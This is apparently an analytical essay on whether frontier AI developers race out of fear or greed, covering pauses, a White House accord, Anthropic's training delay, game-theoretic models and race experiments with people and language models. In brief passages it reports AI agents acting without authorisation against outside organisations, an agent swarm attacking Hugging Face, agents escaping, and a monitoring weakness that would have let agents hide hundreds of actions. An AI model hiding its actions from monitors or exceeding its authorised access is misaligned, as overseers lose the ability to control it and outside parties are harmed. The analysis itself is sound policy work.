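Outside checks on OpenAI's repairs were also incomplete. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research had reviewed the company's internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

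Rivals did not visibly slow down. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the pause, and Freedom Bunker reports that OpenAI itself unveiled a new model, GPT-6 Sol, minutes later. Releases are a poor guide to the pace of training, since companies finish a model well before they sell it, but these releases do show that the pause did not disrupt competition for customers.

OpenAI later said that it had paused at a "real competitive cost". It also complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI paused despite this uncertainty, which is what drives a security dilemma.

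A developer seeking profit would probably have paused too. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might sue or complain to a regulator. Eleven days is a short delay if it prevents a worse accident. Even a developer seeking dominance needs models it can contain. Pauses after accidents show that developers will stop briefly and unilaterally when they face an obvious danger themselves, but reveal little about their motives.

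### Calls for a common brake

Developers have been much quicker to call for shared restraint than to restrain themselves unilaterally. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by developers' employees in July 2026, gives competition as the reason, describing each company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, so the belief is common among people who set the pace of development at rival companies.

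The developers agreed on the need for a way to slow automated AI research, but on little else. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes several of their reservations. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government stepped in.

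The signatories did not commit themselves or their employers to anything. Their statement is still better evidence of fear than a chief executive's speech, because a researcher gains less from looking responsible than a company does, but it is weaker evidence of what the signatories' employers would do.

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei turned the request into a three-step plan. The first step is for each company to admit embedded evaluators. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. The third is to attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei does not insist on this order and expects some steps to be much harder than others.

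He gave two reasons for acting now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was his fear that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn much more from current models, so he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

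Anthropic's one unilateral step, letting the evaluators in, does not slow its development. Every part of the plan that would limit the speed of development depends on rivals, governments or both.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Republic World, *I Love Technology but I Love People More*). He also said that pacing did not mean stopping, and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" (Los Angeles Times). Elon Musk, who leads SpaceXAI, agreed that development needed to slow down.

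Hassabis had already said in January that he would favour a pause if every competitor joined, but Google has shown no public sign of slowing. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. Freedom Bunker reports that he told developers to police themselves without anyone's permission and without a cartel. According to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat, he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. He implied that an industry-wide slowdown is unnecessary if a company can hold back when it sees a danger. That is true when the danger falls mainly on the company itself, but he does not answer Gan's point that a developer ignores the risk that falls on everyone else.

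Amodei thinks a voluntary step can spread to other companies through recruiting, in an account quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies usually take more interest in the practice after a few candidates have done so. This works on profit seekers because it makes safety a way to win scarce staff. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name the practice only because they want to fit in at Anthropic. He also objects that a company could set a good example from second place, without racing for the lead.

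### An accord without a speed limit

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Nobody can enforce it in court, and it doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. In Gan's model, an accord of this kind leaves developers racing as hard as before.

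The Accord is the closest the main American rivals have come to accepting a constraint at the same time. But any of them could have hired an auditor or set up a committee alone without slowing down much, so the agreement is a weak test of whether they would agree to slow down together. A security seeker might have signed because the Accord was what was on offer, while a profit seeker might have signed in the hope of satisfying the public and avoiding stricter rules.

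According to Freedom Bunker, the President had dismissed the September calls for pacing with the words "whoever wins AI, wins". On the day of the signing, he vowed never to "stifle" AI. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, argued that if Amodei truly believed frontier AI could end humanity, he should not be running Anthropic.

California's law on safety frameworks and incident reports binds rival developers whether or not they agree to it, and the laws of New York and Illinois will do the same. The European Union's AI Act goes further, because it covers any developer that offers its models in Europe, including Chinese companies, and requires those with the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks.

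These laws reduce the competitive disadvantage of some kinds of caution, since a company that reports its accidents no longer fears that its competitors will hide theirs. None of them sets a common pace for AI development. California requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but developers still write the frameworks themselves and can revise them, so a company can include an exception that applies when its rivals are careless.

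### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, in a second part of his essay, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, though no accident had forced it to (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities.

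*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's statement about the delay. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January because it had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. Above all, it wanted to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

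Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from capability research to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continue and will make up part of the lost time.

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, the delay uses up about half of it. He puts the lead over Chinese developers at 6 to 12 months at most, and six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that.

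The delay is small relative to Anthropic's pace of progress. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old rate.

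Tech Trenches doubts that anyone could tell whether the delay was real, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggested that Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining other models and need its computers for the next stage anyway, which would make the pause part of the ordinary training cycle.

There is some evidence against this. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing prospectus, filed on 26 October. Tech Trenches concedes that false statements in the prospectus carry legal risk. METR's team, which has worked inside the company since October, may also be able to check the dates. The prospectus makes it likely that Anthropic delayed something, but it does not show what the company would otherwise have done in those weeks.

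Anthropic's delay fits a security seeker better than OpenAI's pause does, because Anthropic acted before anything had gone wrong and without a promise from its rivals. But the weights are the company's most valuable property, so a profit seeker would also pay to protect them from theft. The stock-market listing gave Anthropic another reason to appear responsible. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, though some funds had to buy the stock because an index provider was adding it that day. The transfer of researchers is harder to explain by profit, at least if their new posts are in alignment work that customers cannot see.

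Amodei still rejects a full halt as "infeasible and undesirable". He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This promise depends entirely on what Anthropic believes, not on rivals. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, used numbers to explain the reasoning. If a company believes that AI has about an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if Anthropic leads and 60 per cent if a rival does, it should not stop alone, because it would only hand over the lead.

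The same numbers can justify a short delay. Suppose that six weeks of safety work would raise Anthropic's figure from 80 to 82 per cent. The delay is then worthwhile if the chance that Anthropic would lose its lead as a result is below about 9 per cent. A longer delay would increase that chance, and each extra week of safety work would probably achieve less. A security seeker with these beliefs would pause briefly alone and ask for a law that covers everyone, which is roughly what Anthropic has done.

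### Fourteen days alone, sixty to ninety together

For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research meant to make later models more capable, though safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to make every American frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, so the company would accept a longer delay than its current one if its rivals had to follow the same rule.

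A waiting period works as a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Suppose that each model takes half as long to build as the last because the previous model helps, so that four generations take 120, 60, 30 and 15 days, or 225 in all. If developers must wait 14 days before each model can help with the next, the total rises to 281 days. With a 90-day wait it is 585, and no generation can take less than 90 days however capable the models become. The rule costs little while development is slow and a great deal once it speeds up. (Real developers could keep working with older models during the wait, so the effect would be smaller.)

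The gap between 14 and 90 days suggests how much more cautious Anthropic would be if its rivals were constrained, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic's motive is security or profit. A developer seeking security would fear what careless rivals would do with the extra weeks, while one seeking profit would fear losing customers to them.

Critics suspect a different motive. One quoted by Freedom Bunker says Anthropic missed its schedule and now wants the law to make its competitors wait. Delaying every company equally would not help one that had fallen behind. But a law that copied Anthropic's own rule and covered only models that advance the frontier would exempt followers, who could then catch up with the leader.

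Other parts of Amodei's proposal would burden Anthropic. He wants mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed organisations, which could block a release. Mowshowitz quotes him as opposing any weakening of liability for harm, and as saying that compliance with the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. He would also let states pass stricter laws. A company that asked for regulation in order to profit would normally want protection from both lawsuits and stricter state laws in return, so this is evidence for the security explanation. The evidence is modest, because a company loses nothing by making a proposal that Congress does not pass.

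OpenAI made its own proposal the same day. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods improve, and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI argues for common standards so that cautious companies do not suffer a "competitive disadvantage", according to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*.

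OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. OpenAI has begun to publish its own scores, although it considers them commercially sensitive. This gives rivals information about its progress without requiring anything of them. But scores from different companies are comparable only if the companies test on the same text and that text was not in their models' training data.

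Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal has no first limit, no one to check compliance and no consequence for breaking the rules. The first limit is supposed to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and they invite every frontier developer to make the same commitment. A developer seeking dominance could make that commitment without changing its plans if it trusted its own safeguards.

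## Where the assumption of security-seeking fails

When Altman and Brockman invite every frontier developer to put human control ahead of superintelligence, they assume that their rivals would also rather be safe than win. Much of the case for mutual safety constraints depends on the same assumption. Written out premise by premise, the argument is:

1. Developers want security, so each would accept mutual restraint if it were sure that its rivals would keep to it.
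2. They race because they fear that their rivals would not.
3. Reassurance, such as inspections or costly signals, can remove that fear.
4. Developers will therefore accept mutual constraints.

Even perfect reassurance would not stop a developer that races for some reason other than fear, but such a developer may still accept a constraint on different terms. A developer seeking profit can keep to a common pace because a disaster would end its income, and one seeking dominance can accept a limit if it is also enforced on its rivals. The table shows which remedies still work in each case.

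| Why the developer races | Reassurance | Enforced limit | Smaller prize | Persuasion about the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It wants to dominate | Fails, unless it is also afraid | Works | Works if being ahead brings much less power | Works only if it comes to fear disaster more than it wants to win |
| It thinks disaster is unlikely | Fails | Works, though the developer may oppose it | Works if a lead is worth little more than a tie | Works |
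| Its leaders want restraint, but others in the company do not | Works only if the leaders can act on it | Works | Works | Works if it reaches the people with power |
| It copies a rival's risky conduct or panics when it falls behind | Works if it can see the rival's restraint | Works | Probably helps | Uncertain |

An enforced limit works in every case, but it needs an authority that is willing to act, and between states there is none.

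### Is a race a sign of greed?

Randall Schweller rejects the label "security dilemma" for any situation that includes a greedy state. In *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996), he argued more broadly that states which truly want only security rarely have a reason to fight, so serious competition suggests that at least one of them is greedy. Jervis had started from the opposite claim, that without an international sovereign even states satisfied with the status quo struggle to reach their goals. Applied to AI, Schweller's argument implies that companies which only wanted safety would have found a way to slow down by now.

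The more often security seekers race, the less an observer can infer about a developer's motives from seeing it race. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a developer seeks dominance, and that dominance seekers always race. If security seekers race only 10 per cent of the time, seeing the developer race should raise the observer's estimate to 71 per cent. If they race 90 per cent of the time, it should rise only to 22 per cent. Schweller's inference is therefore sound only if fear seldom makes security seekers compete, and how often it does so is in dispute.

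The political scientist Alexander Wendt used predatory states to explain how international politics becomes competitive. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser replies that fear can be enough. Even if no state is predatory, uncertainty about motives combined with a security dilemma produces the same result. Drawing on Kydd's work, he adds that a spiral can begin if each side thinks the other might already feel safe, because greed is then a more likely explanation for the other's arming.

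Glaser also lists reasons for a state that seeks only security to buy offensive weapons. Attack may have a great advantage over defence, the state may have allies to protect, it may need to retake territory lost early in a war, or the threat of a counterattack may deter its enemies. Similarly, a company that thinks only a very capable model can protect people from another very capable model will build the strongest one it can, even if it has little desire to dominate.

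Schweller's objection is stronger for companies than for states, because companies have an obvious motive for racing besides fear, namely money. But a company can want money without wanting to dominate. A race between developers is therefore some evidence that they aren't purely seeking security, but only weak evidence that they are seeking dominance.

Whether a company wants money or wants to be first matters when someone tries to reduce the winner's payoff. With the dominance seeker's payoffs used earlier, taking away more than a quarter of the winner's payoff would make mutual restraint the better result. A promise to share the winner's profits might do this for a company that wants money. It would have much less effect on a company that wants to be first, which would still be first after giving the money away. Changing that company's choice would require reducing the power that comes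 with a lead, for instance by giving rivals access to the same technology.

### Security through dominance

The political scientist John Mearsheimer expects states to seek dominance because they want security. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he argues that a state can never be certain of other states' intentions and cannot easily tell how much power it needs to be safe. It is therefore safest when no other state can challenge it, and a great power that passes up the chance to reach that position is making a mistake. If he is right, wanting security doesn't lead a state to accept mutual restraint, because restraint leaves its rivals strong enough to threaten it later.

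Defensive realists, who think that states can usually be safe with a moderate amount of power, reply that a bid for dominance makes a state less safe because conquered people resist, occupation is expensive, and other states unite against the aggressor. Kenneth Waltz, the leading theorist of this school, warned that too much strength may lead others to arm and "pool their efforts against the dominant state". According to *The Security Curve and International Politics*, his remark implies that more power makes a state safer up to a point and less safe beyond it. Glenn Snyder offers a different criticism of Mearsheimer, arguing that if every great power wants to expand, then none of them is mistaken about the others, and their competition is justified rather than a tragic result of uncertainty.

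A lasting lead in AI would strengthen Mearsheimer's claim. He thought that no state could dominate the whole world, largely because armies have difficulty crossing oceans, but software crosses them easily. The defensive realists' reply also depends on other states having time to arm and form alliances. If an early lead sped up the leader's own research enough, it might get past the range where more power makes it less secure before anyone could respond.

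But the leader would also have to keep control of what it built, a problem that Mearsheimer's great powers do not have with their armies. Suppose a government values lasting dominance at 10, mutual restraint at 6, a bid for dominance that its rivals defeat at 1, and a disaster at 0. With no risk of disaster, the bid would need a 56 per cent chance of success to match restraint. If the bid carried a 20 per cent risk of disaster, it would need a 72 per cent chance of success when disaster was avoided. If the risk of disaster were 40 per cent, the bid would be no better than restraint even if it were certain to succeed whenever disaster was avoided.

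Friendly signals do little to reassure a government that reasons as Mearsheimer expects, because a rival's intentions may change. Evidence that superintelligence would be hard to control, or that rivals could catch up, gives such a government a better reason to hold back. A company, unlike a state, would still be subject to courts, taxes and police even with a large lead, so it could not be as secure as Mearsheimer's dominant state unless its technology had also put it beyond the reach of its own government.

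### When a developer thinks disaster is unlikely

Two developers can want the same things and still disagree about mutual restraint, because one of them thinks disaster is unlikely. Suppose each values leading at 10, being level with its rival at 8, being behind at 4 and a disaster at 0. Disaster is impossible if both hold back, but if either races, there is some chance of one that ruins both.

| Chance of disaster, as the developer sees it | Value of racing while the rival holds back | Value of mutual restraint | How sure of its rival it must be to hold back |
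|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 | 8 | It races even if it is certain |
| 10% | 9.0 | 8 | It races even if it is certain |
| 30% | 7.0 | 8 | 74% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 8 | 40% |
| 75% | 2.5 | 8 | 15% |

A developer with these values acts like a dominance seeker if it estimates the chance of disaster at below 20 per cent, and like a security seeker if its estimate is higher. Reassurance would not change the choice of a developer with the lower estimate, as in the earlier example of two firms that disagree about the hazard.

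Gan cites estimates on both sides of this threshold, from medians of 5 to 10 per cent in surveys of AI researchers to the AI Futures Project's 75 per cent for a race at full speed.

Leading developers seldom quantified the danger in 2026, but their positions ranged from Amodei's fear of a swarm of AI agents to Zuckerberg's confidence that companies can hold back without a common slowdown. They disagree partly about remedies, since Zuckerberg may believe that the danger is serious but that each company has enough reason to avoid it.

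Disagreement is most dangerous when the most optimistic developer sets the pace. Suppose five developers study the evidence independently, and each has a 20 per cent chance of underestimating the danger badly enough to race. The chance that at least one does so is 67 per cent. The others may then race because they fear falling behind, even if they judged the danger correctly.

Persuasion is the natural remedy, but it matters who does the persuading. When Anthropic says that development is too dangerous at its present speed, critics suspect that it wants to hold its competitors back. Evidence from an organisation that works with several developers, such as METR, is harder to dismiss on those grounds. Accidents can also be persuasive, since a developer that doubts its rival's arguments may believe a detailed report of how that rival's agents escaped. But a company that earns more by moving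 fast has a reason to believe that speed is safe, and it may demand stronger evidence of danger than of safety.

An enforced limit would still benefit an optimistic developer with these values. At a 5 per cent chance of disaster, racing together is worth 7.6 to it, compared with 8 for mutual restraint. But the gain is so small that the developer would oppose the limit if it thought delay would do even modest harm, such as postponing medical discoveries. Reducing the value of leading would also make restraint more attractive. If leading were worth less than about 8.4 instead of 10, the optimist would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone.

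### Companies divided against themselves

The argument for mutual constraints treats a developer as one person with one set of wishes. A company's chief executive may sincerely want restraint while its investors want it to get ahead, and the company's conduct may then be a compromise between them.

Even a minority with different wishes can make restraint less likely. Suppose the leaders have the security seeker's payoffs used earlier, and the investors have the dominance seeker's because their shares gain most if the company pulls ahead. If the leaders have all the influence, the company holds back when it is more than 67 per cent sure that its rival will too. That threshold rises to 80 per cent if the investors have a quarter of the influence, and to 91 per cent if they have two-fifths. If the two groups have equal influence, restraint is never the better choice, however sure the company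 is of its rival.

Investors may also plan to sell their shares before the danger arrives. If the chance of disaster is 10 per cent a year, someone who sells after six months faces only about a 5 per cent chance of disaster while holding the shares, although the speed that raised the share price may also make later years more dangerous. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, a commentary from September 2026, describes Anthropic and OpenAI as competing to dominate the market before share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. A planned listing is a reason to hurry, but the commentary does not identify any decision that either company changed because of it.

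The little direct evidence since then points the other way. Anthropic's shares rose on the day Amodei wrote about its training delay. The rise suggests that investors did not regard six weeks as a serious loss, though it doesn't show that they welcomed the delay, because some funds had to buy the shares that day. How investors would respond to a year's delay is unknown.

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is stronger evidence that the people formally in charge of a developer may not control it. The nonprofit board, which had no duty to maximise investors' profits, dismissed Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor. Altman returned within a week, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. They had accused him of a lack of candour, not of neglecting safety, so investors were not overruling a safety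 decision. But a board that tried to impose a long pause against the wishes of its staff and main investor would have to expect similar resistance.

Staff can also push for caution. Many of the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 work for companies that have not slowed down, and Amodei says that candidates who prefer a responsible employer put pressure on its rivals. Employees who own shares may be torn, because they gain from a slower and safer industry but also from a higher share price.

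Governments also influence developers, as regulators and as customers. Homeland Security Newswire notes that Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. A government with this view could reward speed by buying AI from the supplier with the most capable model. Trump's opposition is evidence of official opinion, but it does not show that government contracts have made any developer go faster.

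Other fields offer examples of both success and failure in managing risk. At the Asilomar conference of 1975, scientists considered the dangers of new DNA technologies, and the conference did much to prevent research from advancing faster than the understanding of its risks. Homeland Security Newswire contrasts these scientists with Boeing, where pressure to catch up with Airbus led the company to hide the limitations of its 737 Max aircraft, and people died as a result. Boeing had strong commercial reasons to want a safe plane, since crashes are ruinous for an aircraft maker, but they did not prevent decisions that endangered its passengers.

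A rival that knows a company is divided will discount its leaders' promises, because the leaders may be unable to keep them or may lose their jobs. To reassure the rival, a commitment would have to bind the company, not only its leaders. A law does this better than a pledge, and it also helps leaders who want restraint, since investors cannot demand that they break it. Companies can partly bind themselves through their own rules, for example by giving an independent committee the power to stop a training run, but the OpenAI case suggests that such a power lasts only as long as staff and investors tolerate it.

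### A race in the laboratory

People may also take risks without carefully weighing the danger, in response to a rival's last move or because they have fallen behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes a test of this by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han. They paired people recruited online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choice.

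| Own choice | Steps forward | Earnings if the rival plays safe | Earnings if the rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2 |

A race lasted at least five rounds. From then on, it had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so the average was nine rounds. The player who went furthest won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared it. The winner might then suffer a setback and lose everything, including the earnings from each round. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe. Domingos and Han set the maximum at 10, 60 or 90 per cent for different pairs.

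These rules make a single unsafe choice very tempting. If both players choose safe for nine rounds, they tie and earn 59 units each, but if one plays unsafe once, that player wins outright and earns 110.4 units. Even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent, one unsafe round in nine brings only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, so the expected earnings are about 99 units. The temptation disappears only if the other player is likely to respond with an unsafe round and catch up.

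Two players who always choose unsafe do badly when the risk is high. Each can expect 27 units if the maximum risk is 60 per cent and 7 if it is 90 per cent, compared with 59 for safe play. At 10 per cent, however, each can expect 61, so the players lose nothing by racing together in that version of the game.

Domingos and Han analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people. They had predicted that players would choose the safe option more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but players chose the unsafe option about 56 per cent of the time in both versions. In a version added later, with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, the figure was 64 per cent. In that version, 69 per cent of the players were from South Africa, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the other two. The differences between the versions were no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled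 for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. A separate test of players' willingness to gamble did not predict how they played.

The opponent's last move was a better predictor. In one of Domingos and Han's analyses, the odds that a player made the unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just done so. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either option, that is equivalent to the chance of an unsafe choice going from 50 to about 70 per cent. In another analysis, which allows for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, the odds were only about a third higher, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

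Evidence for the effect named in the paper's title is even weaker. Players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, but only after a round in which both players had chosen the safe one. This result was significant in just one version of the main analysis (p = 0.048, where the usual threshold is 0.05). If a player had just chosen the unsafe option, being ahead was linked to slightly more unsafe play. Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm them.

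The experiment provides little evidence about whether fear drives developers to race. A player who answers an unsafe move with another may fear losing, but may also be copying or punishing the opponent. Every player had a rival, so the experiment had no comparison group of people developing a technology alone. It also did not test any of the remedies in the argument for mutual constraints, because players could not talk, make an agreement or submit to a common rule.

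A setback in the game also differed from an AI disaster because it could happen only to a winner and hurt no one else. A careful player therefore had nothing to fear from a reckless opponent except losing the race. Unlike the players, companies decide through boards and committees, have far more than £2 at stake, and may not learn of a rival's choice for months. The finding most likely to carry over is that people tend to match their rival's conduct. If companies do the same, visible restraint or recklessness by one could spread to others.

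### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) repeated the race with language models as players. They compared 60 records of play from each of seven models with those of 340 people. The table covers six of the models and gives the share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds and the information that best predicted a player's next choice.

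| Player | Unsafe choices | Best predictor of the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Distance ahead or behind |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Opponent's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | No single factor |
| People | 56% | Opponent's last move |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

The models played differently from one another. GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe almost exactly as often as people did, but its choices did not follow the opponent's last move the way people's did. People also varied much more among themselves. Pham and colleagues grouped similar records into eleven patterns of play, though 13 per cent of the records, including about half of GPT-5.4-nano's, fitted none of them. People showed all eleven patterns, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three.

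Some models may not understand the game. Pham and colleagues questioned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time and a player's expected earnings only 17 per cent. Changing the prompt's description of the company's executive from very cautious to keen on risk also raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Language models therefore cannot stand in for people in such experiments, let alone for companies.

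In races with three to five players, the link between position and unsafe choices also depended on the instructions. When the instructions described no executive, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe move 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last. When they described a risk-taking executive, the order reversed, to 63 per cent when leading and 50 per cent when last. Unsafe moves are faster, so players who often choose them tend to end up in front, and Pham and colleagues suspect that this explains the reversal better than how leaders respond to being ahead. The human results have the same problem, because position there also depends partly on earlier unsafe choices. An experiment that placed players ahead or behind at random could separate the effect of position from the habits that produced it.
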